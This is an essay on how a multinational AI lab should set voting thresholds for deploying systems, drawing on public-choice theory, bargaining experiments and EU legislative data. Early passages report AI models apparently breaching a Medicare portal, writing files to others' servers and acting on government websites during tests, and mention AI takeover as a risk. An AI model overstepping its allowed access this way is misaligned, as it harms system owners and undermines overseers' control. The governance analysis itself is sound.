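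A government has to rely on expert judgement to assess the worst outcomes. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive most risks from advanced AI, including large cyberattacks, new biological weapons and mass surveillance. They see a greater and less reversible danger in AI systems that permanently take control away from people. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task.

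Such figures cover the whole future of AI, so a state cannot use 10% as the chance that one deployment ends in disaster. It needs to know how much that deployment adds to the risk. Even a very small addition could matter, because a one-in-10,000 chance of losing €10 trillion has the same expected cost, €1 billion, as a one-in-ten chance of losing €10 billion. For a possible €10 trillion loss, a state would have to distinguish a chance of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000, and nobody knows how to do that for AI.

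### Inside the lab, as a service, or as published weights

When the lab's members vote to deploy a system, they may be voting to let only the lab's own staff use it, to offer it as a service where customers send requests to the lab's computers, or to publish its weights.

The model that entered the Medicare portal was internal, and the Claude models were only undergoing tests, so a charter that required a vote only for public releases would have covered neither case. Use inside the lab seems safest because few people have access and the lab can switch the system off, but what a system can reach may matter more than who is using it. A joint lab could therefore require a vote before giving any powerful system open access to the internet, even for a test.

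A service reaches many more people, but the lab can monitor how they use it, block some users and withdraw it. Withdrawing it prevents further harm but doesn't undo the harm already done. Files that an agent wrote to someone else's server remain there, and criminals still know about any security flaws they have found. The damage also grows until somebody notices it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI admitted that early signs of misbehaviour "could have triggered an earlier response", ITPro reports.

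Once the weights are public, the lab can neither see how people use them nor take them back. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Bostrom and colleagues give an older example of a release that could not be reversed. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, expecting that they "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and no later vote could have recalled them.

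The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference. A member estimates a 5% chance that the others will approve a harmful system over its objection, and expects to bear 10% of the damage. The lab needs 13 weeks to notice the problem and withdraw the system, but if the weights are public, the damage lasts two years, until companies have replaced the vulnerable software.

| Form of deployment | Damage per week | Weeks | Total damage | Expected cost to the member |
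|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the lab | €50 million | 13 | €650 million | €3.25 million |
| Service | €1 billion | 13 | €13 billion | €65 million |
| Published weights | €1 billion | 104 | €104 billion | €520 million |

If the lab could cut the 13 weeks to two, the expected cost of the service would fall to €10 million. The cost of publishing the weights would stay at €520 million, because the lab could not end the problem after noticing it. A member that trusts the lab's monitoring and halting rules can therefore accept a lower deployment threshold for a service. The vote is members' last chance to prevent harm from published weights, and waiting before publishing them may have value in itself.

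Bostrom and colleagues similarly conclude that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can reverse an action, though they may still waste resources on undoing mistakes, notice the damage too late or repeatedly undo each other's actions. But a thief who posts an internal model's weights online turns the mildest form of deployment into the most dangerous one without any vote. The members' estimates for the first two rows should include that possibility.

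### Why payment after the event may fail

Under Buchanan and Tullock's definition, a person bears an external cost if they can neither prevent the damage nor claim compensation for it. A member sure of full compensation would therefore bear no external costs, even if it lost every vote. So a compensation fund could justify a lower deployment threshold, but only if the fund can pay, and it might not be able to.

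The loss may be larger than the fund. If the lab had €10 billion, it could fully compensate a member that lost €8 billion, but it could cover only 5% of a €200 billion loss. The European Future AI Initiative will start with little more than €1 billion, and will presumably spend most of it on research. The members could promise to pay the rest from their national budgets, but the majority that approved the deployment would then have to pay a very large sum to the states it outvoted. And if the lab's liability stops at €10 billion, it has too little reason to prevent a €200 billion disaster, because it would pay no more than it would for a €10 billion one.

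A loss that hits every member at once is also hard to compensate. Insurance works for house fires because few houses burn down in the same year, so the other owners can cover the losses. If a deployment damages banks and power networks in all nine states, each government will need its money at home. Any members that suffered less could still pay something, but the fund would be least able to cover claims when they were largest.

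Some losses are also permanent. Money can rebuild a power station or replace software, but it cannot bring back people who have died or restore a government's control over its territory. Compensating survivors may be fair, but it does not eliminate the loss. In the extreme case that worries Scher and colleagues, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

Even when a loss is affordable and repairable, the victim may not be compensated if they cannot show who caused it. Australia did not hear about the Medicare breach for twelve weeks. Huamani and Burke also report that Transluce, an AI research lab, found suspicious activity on several government websites but could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. Harm would be even harder to trace after a model's weights were released, because an attacker could be running a modified copy anywhere.

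Paying before the vote, as with the repairs to hospital systems in the earlier example, avoids some of these problems. It can reduce the harm itself, and the recipients do not have to rely on a promise. But it works only for risks that members can foresee and fix. A state that fears an unknown or irreparable harm will still want a vote that can stop the deployment.

### Countries without a vote

Unanimity reduces external costs to zero only for members. Suppose a deployment would earn each of nine members €1 billion and cost countries outside the lab €50 billion. All nine vote yes, so the external cost is zero in the two-cost model, but the world is €41 billion worse off. In principle the outsiders could pay the members not to deploy, but they may not know about the plan in time, and each would prefer that the others pay.

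The model includes a loss only if it falls on a member of the lab. Australia is one of the nine founders in Forethought's plan, so if it voted against a deployment, its losses would be external costs. But Australia is not part of the European Future AI Initiative. If that lab caused a breach like the one in June, its members' calculations would leave out the same damage to the same portal, even if the lab's charter required all seven states to agree.

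Bostrom and colleagues imagine a risky initiative that any of three agents could carry out. Two of the three favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect are against it. A vote among everyone affected might then be morally better than a vote among the three. Bostrom and colleagues also note that excluding people who lack the ability to act biases the vote, since some may lack it precisely because they thought the initiative was a bad idea. A joint lab could easily have this bias, since the states most willing to pay for frontier AI are the most likely to join. Its members could err in the same direction, and a higher threshold would do little to correct that.

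Bostrom and colleagues do not settle how far the vote should extend, but they say that a country that intends to ignore the result should perhaps not help decide it. For a joint lab, giving every affected country a vote would often mean giving one to nearly every country. A more modest charter could give outsiders advance notice, a hearing before major deployments and a right to claim damages, though their claims would face the same obstacles as members' claims.

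Outsiders can also penalize labs under their own laws. Australia plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Penalties could make members count some harm to outsiders as a cost to themselves. But a country with a large market can threaten a lab's income more credibly than one with a small market, and no country can fine a lab enough to cover a global disaster.

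A member's vote does not protect it from other labs either. By the late 1970s, only four governments seem to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it. Similarly, nine states could agree never to publish a model's weights, and a rival lab could still publish those of a similar model. Bringing that rival into the joint lab would give the members a say over its releases, but they might then need its agreement too.

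## How much bargaining and delay does a higher threshold add?

Each additional member government whose agreement a lab needs can ask for something in return. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, chapter 8 of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock explain why the time and effort spent bargaining over these requests rise so sharply near unanimity. Later experiments and the record of European law-making mostly support the direction of this effect but differ widely on its size.

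### A vote that nobody can replace

People who could gain from an agreement can usually share the gain in many ways. Each wants as much as the others will tolerate, so each pretends to care less about the deal than they do. Buchanan and Tullock imagined two people, with stocks of apples and coconuts, who would both benefit from trading. The two could settle anywhere between the worst terms each would accept, a gap known as the bargaining range. Haggling within that range is a waste for the pair as a whole, because whatever one wins, the other loses. Buchanan and Tullock expected rational people to reach a deal in the end, but they thought the haggling could waste more than the deal was worth.

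Buyers and sellers haggle little in a competitive market because a seller can replace a buyer who refuses the going price. A threshold below unanimity has a similar effect. If a lab needs six of nine votes and has five, any of the other four members can supply the sixth. A government that wants a data centre in exchange for its vote has to worry that one of the other three will ask for less. If all nine must agree, that government has no competitors. If the release is worth €100 million to each of the other eight, it could demand almost €800 million.

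Buchanan and Tullock give a real example from town planning. In some towns, the owners of a fifth of the property in an area can block an exception to the building rules, so a developer needs the owners of four-fifths to consent or at least not object. An owner who turns down a reasonable offer risks getting nothing, because too few neighbours may join the protest. If the developer needed every owner's consent, the most stubborn one could hold out for the whole profit.

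Buchanan and Tullock also expected more stubbornness in groups whose members differ a lot, because people bargain harder when they are unsure what the others want. Members of these groups also have the most to fear from being outvoted, so decision costs and external costs are both high, and Buchanan and Tullock advised such groups to decide fewer things together. Seven EU governments that bargain with each other every week can probably manage a higher threshold than seven states with no such history, though they may also need one less.

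### More votes, or tougher voters?

A higher threshold can cause delay because more members have to say yes. It can also make each member more demanding, because its vote is worth more. The next table separates these effects for a lab with nine members. One member proposes a deployment, and each of the other eight independently accepts with the same probability.

| Votes needed | Chance of passing if each accepts 90% of the time | Chance of passing if each accepts 80% of the time |
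|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96% | 99% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 94% |
| 7 | 96% | 80% |
| 8 | 81% | 50% |
| 9 | 43% | 17% |

If the threshold rises from six of nine members to all nine and nobody's behaviour changes, the chance of passing falls from 99.5% to 43%. If having a veto also makes members tougher, so that each accepts only 80% of the time, the chance falls to 17%. If each failed attempt adds two months, the average delay under unanimity is less than three months in the first case and about ten in the second.

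A higher threshold could also make members more willing to accept a proposal. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, point out that a voter with a veto may not want to be the one who blocks it. They ran an experiment to find out whether a higher threshold makes members more or less willing to agree.

Their 48 participants, all Oxford students, played in groups of three with £20 to divide. In each round, every student proposed a division, all three voted on each proposal, and a computer picked one proposal to count. If that proposal had enough votes, the game ended. If not, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students played under majority rule, which required two votes, and the other half under unanimity. Each student played 15 games with changing partners and received their share of the money from one game.

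In the standard theory of this game, there is no delay under either rule. If the first proposal fails, £18 remains, and each player can expect a third of that, or £6, on average. An offer of £6 or slightly more, about 30% of the original sum, should therefore be enough to win a player's vote. Under majority rule the proposer pays one other player and keeps around £14, and under unanimity the proposer pays both and keeps around £8.

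First-round proposals passed 87% of the time under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap arose because voters were tougher under unanimity. Offers above 31% of the money did equally well under both rules, but when offers were at about the level the theory predicts, students rejected 64% of them under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. They rejected all lower offers under unanimity and 92% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg's explanation, which is close to Buchanan and Tullock's, is that someone who votes no under majority rule may get nothing in the next proposal, while under unanimity the next proposal has to include them.

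Students gained little by rejecting an offer under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg could compare the rejected offer with the next one in 22 cases. The rejected offers averaged 28% of £20, or £5.60. In the next round, the same students were offered an average of 32% of £18, or £5.76. They gained an average of 16 pence, and each rejection cost their group £2.

The two rules also led to very different divisions. Under unanimity, nearly every proposal gave each person at least 30%. Under majority rule, many students first proposed equal shares, then learned they could leave one person out. In the last ten games, more than three-quarters of proposals gave somebody nothing. The partner whose vote the proposer wanted got 42% on average, and the proposer kept most of the rest. Unanimity protected people from exclusion and caused more delay, as Buchanan and Tullock expected. But Miller and Vanberg ran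 only two sessions under each rule, and few groups reached a second round, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) reports a larger experiment that weakens the case that voters become tougher. In it, 101 students bargained in groups of three or seven, and the money halved after each failed round. In groups of three, 88% of first proposals passed under majority rule and 74% under unanimity, compared with 75% and 67% in groups of seven. Unanimity again caused more delay, but the gap was no wider in the larger groups, contrary to Buchanan and Tullock's prediction.

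Once Miller and Vanberg took account of what each person was offered, unanimity did not generally make people more likely to vote no. Only groups of three still showed some sign of this effect. In groups of seven, unanimity seems to have had the opposite effect. Students offered less than an equal share accepted 75% of the time under unanimity and 51% under majority rule.

Proposals in the larger groups failed partly because proposers asked for more under unanimity, averaging 1.28 times an equal share in groups of seven and 1.07 times in groups of three. A joint lab with seven or nine members should therefore expect delay mainly because it needs more votes and because whoever drafts the deal may ask for too much. It has less reason to expect that a veto will change how every government votes.

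### Talking before the vote

The students in these experiments, unlike diplomats, could not talk to each other. Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, added chat to a similar game. Their 155 participants, from the University of California, Los Angeles, divided 250 tokens in groups of five. Every division required unanimous agreement, and groups lost 20% of the tokens after each failed round. In half the sessions, members could send public or private messages before the proposer made an offer.

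In the last five of 15 games, 44% of first proposals failed in groups that could not talk, compared with 7% in groups that could. Groups that could not talk kept 85% of the tokens, while those that could kept 99%. Without talk, only 6% of proposals failed in the first game, but failures became more common as students gained experience. If a joint lab's first few unanimous votes go smoothly, requiring unanimity may still cause delays later.

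Agranov and Tergiman read the messages to find out why talking worked. Students appealed to fairness in about 80% of the conversations and lobbied for their own share in only 21%. Nearly everyone who wrote did so publicly. In the groups with chat, 94% of the proposals that passed at once were exact equal splits, compared with 13% in the groups without it. Even when nobody in a chat group wrote anything before the offer, more than 80% of proposals were equal splits, so the students had probably come to expect them from earlier games.

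Talk has a very different effect under majority rule. In an earlier experiment, Agranov and Tergiman found that people mostly sent private messages and competed for a place in the winning group by accepting less for their votes, which left more for the proposer. Members of a joint lab with a threshold of six might do the same and leave three governments out of the talks.

Talking also takes time, but Agranov and Tergiman's game did not penalize it. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* (Merkel and Vanberg, 2020), each second of conversation increased the chance that bargaining would break down before anyone could make an offer. If it did, each player got a fixed payment, and these payments added up to less than the amount they were bargaining over. Unanimity led to more talking and more breakdowns than majority rule when the payments were unequal, but not when they were equal.

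A likely reason is that an equal split is the obvious compromise only when everyone would do equally well without a deal. Someone who would do better than the others can argue for more, and the others can argue back. Governments in a joint lab would differ greatly in this, since a country with its own leading AI companies can walk away more easily than one with none. Talking should still help them, but probably less than it helped the students in Los Angeles.

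### Faster laws in the European Union

The European Union offers evidence from real governments. The European Commission proposes laws, and national ministers vote on them in the Council. Some laws require unanimity, while others need only a qualified majority. In the 1980s and 1990s, that meant about five-sevenths of the votes, weighted roughly by country size. In a lab with nine equal votes, that share would fall between six and seven votes. In 1987, a treaty reform called the Single European Act extended qualified majority voting to many more subjects.

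In *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, Schulz and König (2000) collected 5,183 proposals for binding laws from 1984 to 1994. By the end of 1995 the Council had decided about 72% of them. The median proposal took 156 days, but one from 1984 on exemptions from value-added tax took 3,626 days, almost ten years. Schulz and König estimated that proposals requiring unanimity waited more than 4.8 times as long as those that a majority could pass.

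To explain the difference, they imagine seven ministers in a line, ordered by how much of some policy each wants. Under unanimity, the existing policy cannot change if it lies between what the first and seventh ministers want, because any move would make one of them worse off. If five votes are enough, the policy cannot change only if it lies between what the third and fifth want. Ministers can break a deadlock by offering side payments or trading votes on other laws, but those deals take time, and a higher threshold makes them necessary more often.

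The estimate comes from survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying how long something takes to happen. These methods can include proposals that were still waiting when the data ended, so the slowest cases are not dropped. Schulz and König also adjusted for the year, the type of law and several policy areas, but they could not adjust for how controversial each proposal was. Governments tend to keep unanimity for the subjects they care about most, such as tax, and proposals on those subjects might have moved slowly under any rule. The true effect of the threshold may therefore be much smaller than 4.8. In the raw data, majority voting also seems to have helped mainly in the first 300 days. After that, a waiting proposal was about equally likely to get a decision under either rule.

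Giving the European Parliament a formal role had nearly as large an effect, making proposals take about 3.9 times as long. The reforms often introduced majority voting and a stronger Parliament together. By these estimates, a law that moved from unanimity without the Parliament to majority voting with it would still take four-fifths as long as before. A joint lab that lowered its deployment threshold but gave an expert board a veto would probably save little time too, though the board might be worth having for its judgement.

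Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) examined 1,262 directives proposed from 1974 to 1995. (A directive sets a goal and leaves each country to write its own rules for reaching it.) Golub concluded that the reforms had made law-making harder overall, although majority voting was associated with faster decisions in his data too. He also challenged the common belief that national vetoes had paralysed the Council in the 1970s. The median time to adopt a directive fell from 1,177 days for those proposed in 1974 to 236 days for those proposed in 1978, when governments supposedly still insisted on consensus.

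Golub criticised an early version of Schulz and König's work for mixing directives with routine regulations, such as yearly updates to farm prices. He also objected that they assigned each proposal a single voting rule, though a proposal made under unanimity in 1985 could have come under majority voting two years later. Schulz and König answered that directives were less than a fifth of EU laws, so results for directives alone could mislead.

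The dispute continued in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making* (König, 2008). König counted how often ministers had to discuss a proposal rather than approve it without debate. Between 1987 and 1993 they discussed 27% of directives (129) and 16% of regulations (362), which supports Golub's view that directives were more contentious in those years. From 1995 to 1999 the order was reversed. König also complained that some of Golub's findings had changed direction from one paper to the next, and that a later paper Golub co-wrote contradicted some of his results on majority voting.

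Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, found serious problems with the methods of all four survival analyses he reviewed. Using his own improved model, he still found that majority voting had sped up the most important types of law. König (2007) also found that majority voting made decisions easier between 1984 and 1999, even though the overall process was slowing. Researchers mostly agree on the direction of the effect despite their disagreements about method, so majority voting probably did speed up decisions in that period. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the effect may have disappeared for directives after the EU's enlargement in 2004.

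### How steep is the curve?

How steeply decision costs rise with the threshold matters a great deal for choosing one. In the deployment example with nine members, decision costs were 7.9 at six votes and 40 at nine, about five times as high. Schulz and König's estimate of 4.8 times is close to this, but Miller and Vanberg's first experiment suggests a smaller increase. Majority rule in that experiment required two votes out of three, the same share as six out of nine. First proposals failed 30% of the time under unanimity, compared with 13% under majority rule, or about 2.3 times as often.

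Suppose decision costs stay at 7.9 for six votes and follow the formula 7.9(*k*/6)^*a*, where a larger *a* makes the curve steeper. If costs at nine votes are 4.8 times those at six, *a* is about 3.9 and six votes remains the best threshold, though seven is almost as good. If they are only 2.3 times as high, *a* is about 2.1 and the best threshold rises to eight.

Waiting times and failed votes don't fully measure decision costs, because they leave out what members concede to get a deal. But a founding government that expects talks to go as they did among the Oxford students should want a higher deployment threshold than one that expects them to go as they did in Brussels. It might accept unanimity if it also thinks talking will help as much as it did in Los Angeles.

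### From dividing money to judging safety

In the experiments, a proposal that passed could leave a player without a share, but it could not leave anyone worse off than no deal would have. Miller and Vanberg designed their game this way to study decision costs without external costs. A no vote was therefore a bid for a better share or a protest against an unfair one, and the delay was a pure loss to the group.

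A government that votes against deploying an AI system may believe that the system is dangerous, and if it is right, the delay prevents harm. It may instead be holding out for a concession in return for its vote. The minutes could look the same in both cases, with eight votes in favour, one against and six months of talks. Knowing what would change the ninth government's mind would help to distinguish them. A holdout will accept almost any valuable concession, while a worried government wants more tests, a smaller release or protection for its hospitals. But a holdout has every reason to say that it is worried about safety. A charter could make holding out harder by allowing members to trade votes only for measures that reduce the risk or compensate for it, though governments might still make other deals in private.

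Safety votes also lack an obvious fair answer. Five students can split 250 tokens equally, but nine states cannot each take a ninth of a deployment. They can bargain over its terms, such as who gets access and when, but may disagree about what is fair. However, governments could learn new facts from talking, such as evidence of a security flaw that only one of them had seen, whereas everyone in the experiments already knew all the facts.

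The money also shrank at a known rate. A lab's opportunity could shrink much faster if a rival were close behind, or it could grow, as the money sometimes does in experiments by Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman. Anonymous students who will never meet again have no reputation to protect. A government that withholds its vote on one release to extract concessions will need the other governments' votes on later decisions, which should restrain it. But it may also have promised its voters that it would not give in, which could make it more stubborn than the students.

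The experiments are still useful because they show how much delay bargaining alone can produce. Groups of five lost 15% of their money even though nobody disagreed about the facts and everyone could have gained by agreeing at once. A joint lab with a unanimity rule should therefore not assume that caution causes all its delays. The groups were also about the right size. Buchanan and Tullock had to reason from committees and towns to nations, but applying results from seven students to seven states at least doesn't require extrapolating to a larger group.

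### Smaller decisions

Buchanan and Tullock suggest reducing bargaining by lowering the threshold or by making each decision smaller. In their example, two traders could exchange a few apples for a few coconuts, see that both are better off, and trade again. Each exchange leaves less to gain from the next, so the traders have less reason to spend time haggling, and by the last exchange they hardly haggle at all.

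A joint lab could apply this to deployment by voting in stages. The members might first approve use by the lab's own engineers, then a service for a thousand customers, then one for a hundred thousand, and finally a general release. An example with invented numbers illustrates when voting in stages would save effort. The whole deployment is worth €900 million. Members spend €1 million bargaining over a stage worth €100 million, €4 million over one worth €200 million, and €9 million over one worth €300 million. Preparing each vote costs another €5 million.

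| Equal stages | Value of each stage | Total bargaining | Preparing the votes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €900 million | €81 million | €5 million | €86 million |
| 3 | €300 million | €27 million | €15 million | €42 million |
| 4 | €225 million | €20 million | €20 million | €40 million |
| 9 | €100 million | €9 million | €45 million | €54 million |

Splitting the decision into four stages costs less than half as much as holding a single vote, but with nine stages the lab spends most of the money on preparing votes. This saving depends on the assumption that bargaining costs grow faster than the amount at stake. If members spent €1 million on bargaining for every €100 million at stake, whatever the stage's size, they would spend €9 million however they divided the decision, and extra votes would only add to the cost.

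Staging also works only if a member that blocks one stage cannot use that vote to threaten the others. If a no vote on the engineers' use ends the whole project, a holdout can threaten all €900 million at the first vote. The two traders avoid some of this problem because each keeps what they gained from earlier exchanges even if the next one fails. Similarly, a failed vote on serving a hundred thousand customers should leave the service for the first thousand running.

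Cautious governments may prefer each permission to expire unless the members renew it, so that they have a chance to stop a system that has turned out badly. But by the time a permission comes up for renewal, the lab has hired staff and signed contracts, and customers rely on the service, so a holdout can demand more for its vote than it could have at the start. A lab that uses expiry dates should be wary of requiring unanimity for renewals.

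Deploying in small stages could also work against a minority. If four of nine states would have blocked a general release, each might still find some early stage too minor to oppose, and by the time they object, the system may be too widely used to withdraw. To guard against this, the charter could treat a large expansion as a new deployment that needs the full threshold, even if earlier stages needed fewer votes.

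Publishing a model's weights is much harder to divide into smaller decisions. The lab could let a few approved researchers examine the weights first, but it couldn't limit the release once anyone could download the file. The members would therefore have to bargain over nearly the whole decision at once, and if the charter required unanimity for it, holdouts would also have the most leverage.

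## When is delay worth its cost?

If the members of a joint lab spend two months arguing over who gets a data centre, they release the same system they could have released two months earlier. If they spend that time on testing or further training instead, they might find a dangerous flaw or produce a better system. When the members learn something or get a better option by waiting, they should subtract that gain from the decision cost of the delay.

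In the deployment example, requiring six votes beats requiring seven by only about 0.6, so seven would be best if the extra delay produced evidence worth more than that. But the lab could get the same evidence without giving anyone more bargaining power, by scheduling more tests before the vote and still requiring six votes. The stronger reason to connect delay with the threshold is that the voting rule affects whether members choose to wait when they should.

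### What a test is worth

Suppose a release would earn the members €300 million if the system is safe and cost them €600 million if it has a serious flaw, which they think is 20% likely. Releasing it now is worth €120 million on average. A three-month test would cost €30 million in lost income. With a test that raised no false alarms, the members could expect €210 million if it caught every flaw and €150 million if it caught half. Such a test is worth running as long as it catches more than a quarter of flaws.

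Testing first is less attractive if the lab can withdraw the system. If it could shut down a flawed service after €100 million of damage, an immediate release would be worth €220 million, slightly more than running a perfect test first. A lab cannot recall published weights, so the larger loss applies to them.

A single owner would make this comparison and wait whenever waiting was worth more, but a group that votes may not wait even then, and even if all its members agree on the numbers.

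### Why a majority may settle too early

In *Majority Rule in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, Eraslan and Merlo (2002) study a group that bargains over a sum that changes at random. In each round, a randomly chosen member either proposes a division or passes. If too few members accept, the group tries again with a new sum and possibly a new proposer.

Suppose three members have 24 to divide now. In every later round the sum is 24 or 48, with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.8, so a payment one round later is worth 80% as much. If the group holds out for 48, let *W* be the value of reaching the next round. Half the time the 48 arrives, and half the time the group has to wait again, so *W* = 0.5 × 48 + 0.5 × 0.8*W*, which gives *W* = 40. That is worth 32 today, which is more than 24, so the group should turn down the 24 and wait.

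Under unanimity, the proposer waits. Each of the three members can expect a third of the 32, or 10.67, by waiting. To divide the 24 now, the proposer would have to give the other two a total of 21.33 and would keep only 2.67.

Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote. If the members expect the group to accept whatever sum comes next, the next round is worth 36 on average, or 28.8 today. Each member's share of that is 9.6, so the proposer can buy one vote for 9.6, keep 14.4, and give the third member nothing. If the members instead expected the group to hold out for 48, the proposer would still buy one vote, for 10.67, and keep 13.33.

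The member who sells its vote for 9.6 knows that it may get more by waiting, but also that the next proposer may leave it out. Compared with going on to the next round, the two who settle gain 4.8 between them and the third loses 9.6. The third member's loss is an external cost, which the other two ignore because they don't bear it.

A majority will wait if the future sum is large enough. If that sum is 96 instead of 48, waiting is worth 64 today and a proposer must offer 21.33 to win one vote, so a proposer with 24 to divide would rather pass. When the larger sum is between 54 and 66, the outcome depends on what members expect of each other. Eraslan and Merlo give an example with sums of 1 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.99. Under majority rule, three members get an average total of 1.96 if they expect one another to wait, but 1.485 if they expect one another to settle. In their model,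 unanimity always gives a total at least as high as any other threshold does.

With sums of 24 and 48, a lab of nine members would settle at once if it needed six votes or fewer and wait if it needed eight or nine. With seven, it could do either. If six votes were enough, for example, six member states might release an early version on terms that give them the income and the first access, although the nine together would gain more from a version with six more months of work.

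Eraslan and Merlo point out that the problem would disappear if members could sign binding contracts about who will share in a later agreement. A joint lab could do something similar by giving each member a fixed ninth of the income, regardless of how that member votes. Each would then compare 2.67 now with 3.56 from waiting, and all nine would vote to wait under any threshold. Writing these income shares into a charter seems feasible, but it would be much harder to fix each member's share of influence over how the lab uses a system.

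### An experiment with a growing sum

Eraslan and Merlo assume that players calculate perfectly, so nobody in their model wastes time under unanimity. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2020) tested whether real people wait when they should. They had 288 students at the University of California, San Diego, play 12 games each in groups of three. Every game began with $24. In some sessions the sum stayed at $24. In others, each later round offered an even chance of $24 or a larger sum, which was $48 in some sessions and $96 in the rest. Half the groups needed two votes to agree and half needed three, which made six treatments. After each round without agreement, there was a 20% chance that the computer would end the game and nobody would get anything. Players could chat before each proposal.

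| Sums in later rounds | Votes needed | Average payout to the group | Games settled for $24 | Games that paid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | 2 of 3 | $23.63 | 98% | 2% |
| $24 | 3 of 3 | $22.75 | 95% | 5% |
| $24 or $48 | 2 of 3 | $26.50 | 59% | 15% |
| $24 or $48 | 3 of 3 | $26.13 | 31% | 30% |
| $24 or $96 | 2 of 3 | $47.13 | 38% | 22% |
| $24 or $96 | 3 of 3 | $56.25 | 9% | 34% |

Groups using majority rule were much more likely to agree prematurely, settling for $24 when a larger sum was possible. When the sum could reach $96, groups earned $9 more on average under unanimity. When it could reach only $48, they earned no more under unanimity, because waiting longer also meant losing more games. Those groups were also somewhat unlucky, since the computer ended their games after about 24% of failed rounds when the intended chance was 20%.

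The opposite mistake is unjustified delay, which means holding out when nothing better can come. Groups rarely made it once the larger sum had arrived. With $48 available, they failed to agree in 9% of rounds under unanimity and 2% under majority rule. With $96, the figures were 3% and 4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Agranov and colleagues conclude that unanimity's benefits exceeded its costs. But the results were less favourable to unanimity in sessions with a fixed $24, where every delay was a waste. Agranov and colleagues report in a 2022 version that those groups failed to agree in 26% of rounds under unanimity and 10% under majority rule, though the extra delay cost them less than a dollar per game.

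The veto helped mainly by correcting bad proposals. When the $24 could grow to $48, about half of proposers chose to wait under either rule. When the others proposed dividing the $24, voters rejected the proposal 58% of the time under unanimity and 7% under majority rule. Voters were not simply asking for a bigger share, since under unanimity even an equal three-way split of $24 passed less often when the sum could grow more. It passed 97% of the time when the sum was fixed, 57% when it could reach $48, and 35% when it could reach $96. In the $96 case, 74% of the rejections of small sums came from a single no vote. A veto can therefore let one patient government stop the others from settling for too little, though it can also let a holdout demand a data centre.

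When the sum could reach $48, majority groups passed up the $24 in 54% of rounds, although the theory predicts they should never have waited. Many of them shared equally among all three members, and groups that talked about fairness waited more often, presumably because their members were less afraid of being left out. A lab whose majority usually shares with the states it outvotes should likewise have less trouble with premature agreement. But the students knew the odds and the size of the prize, which governments would have to guess when deciding whether to deploy now or test for longer.

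### The option to wait

Members may also want to wait because they do not yet know how a system will affect them. A government might learn within a year whether its hospitals can replace their old software, and then vote differently. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group that can approve an irreversible project now or vote on it again later, when members know more about their own interests. The model assumes that members cannot pay each other for votes.

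This example uses their formulas with nine members and invented amounts. A project costs every member the same sum each year for two years. Each year, each member has an even chance of a €100 million benefit, independently of the others. Members know whether they will benefit this year but not whether they will benefit next year. The table shows what one member expects in total, in millions of euros.

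| Cost to each member per year | Does this member benefit this year? | Approval now | Waiting, if approval takes 5 votes | Waiting, if approval takes 6 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 20.0 | 24.3 | 14.4 |
| 78 | Yes | −6.0 | −7.2 | −1.6 |

The cheap project is good for the group, but with a threshold of five this member votes to wait, because the project has a 50% chance of passing next year and waiting spares the member this year's loss. With a threshold of six, that chance is only 25%, so the member approves the project now.

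The expensive project is bad for the group, and this member expects to lose from it over the two years. If approval takes five votes, the member still votes yes, because the others may impose the project next year and it would rather have this year's benefit first. If approval takes six, it feels safe enough to wait. Requiring one more vote therefore makes members more willing to approve the good project and less willing to approve the bad one.

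Messner and Polborn find that if every level of cost is equally likely, the best threshold is between 7/11 (about 64%) and two-thirds of the votes, which means six votes out of nine. Simple majority would be best if voters could not wait, but the option to wait makes it the worst rule in the range they consider, worse even than unanimity. Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, reach a similar conclusion about an electorate that votes repeatedly on an irreversible step. A supermajority requirement that is too low can do much more damage than one that is too high. Founders who are unsure whether to require six or seven votes for an irreversible deployment therefore have some reason to choose seven.

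The option to wait can also hurt a group, though it never hurts a single owner. Messner and Polborn find that in groups of more than five, one final vote by simple majority does better on average than the best fixed threshold with a second chance to vote. This doesn't mean a lab should forbid itself more testing, because the members they study learn separately about their own interests, while a test that finds a dangerous flaw can inform all members at once.

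The disadvantage disappears if the group can set a different threshold for each vote, roughly a simple majority for the first and at least 7/11 if the project is proposed again. Messner and Polborn doubt that groups can usually enforce such a rule, because supporters could present an old project as a new one. A lab could check whether two models have identical weights, but a week of extra training would change the weights and reopen the argument about whether the model is new.

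In the model, a large group does best with a supermajority even when it can reverse a project. If ending a project takes as many votes as starting it, the best threshold stays between 7/11 and three-quarters. Under simple majority, members would vote on this year's benefit alone and pay little attention to whether the project was worth its cost. A higher threshold makes each decision last longer, so members have to consider later years too.

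### Learning from use

In Messner and Polborn's model, members learn even if they don't undertake the project. But a government may have to use some AI systems to find out whether it benefits from them. In *Learning While Voting*, Strulovici (2010) studies groups that learn this way and finds that sharing control makes them too reluctant to experiment.

In his main model, the group chooses at every moment between a safe option, which pays everyone the same, and a risky one, which is good for some members and bad for others. A member who does well from the risky option becomes a sure winner. The rest remain unsure and grow more pessimistic over time. If the group returns to the safe option, all learning stops.

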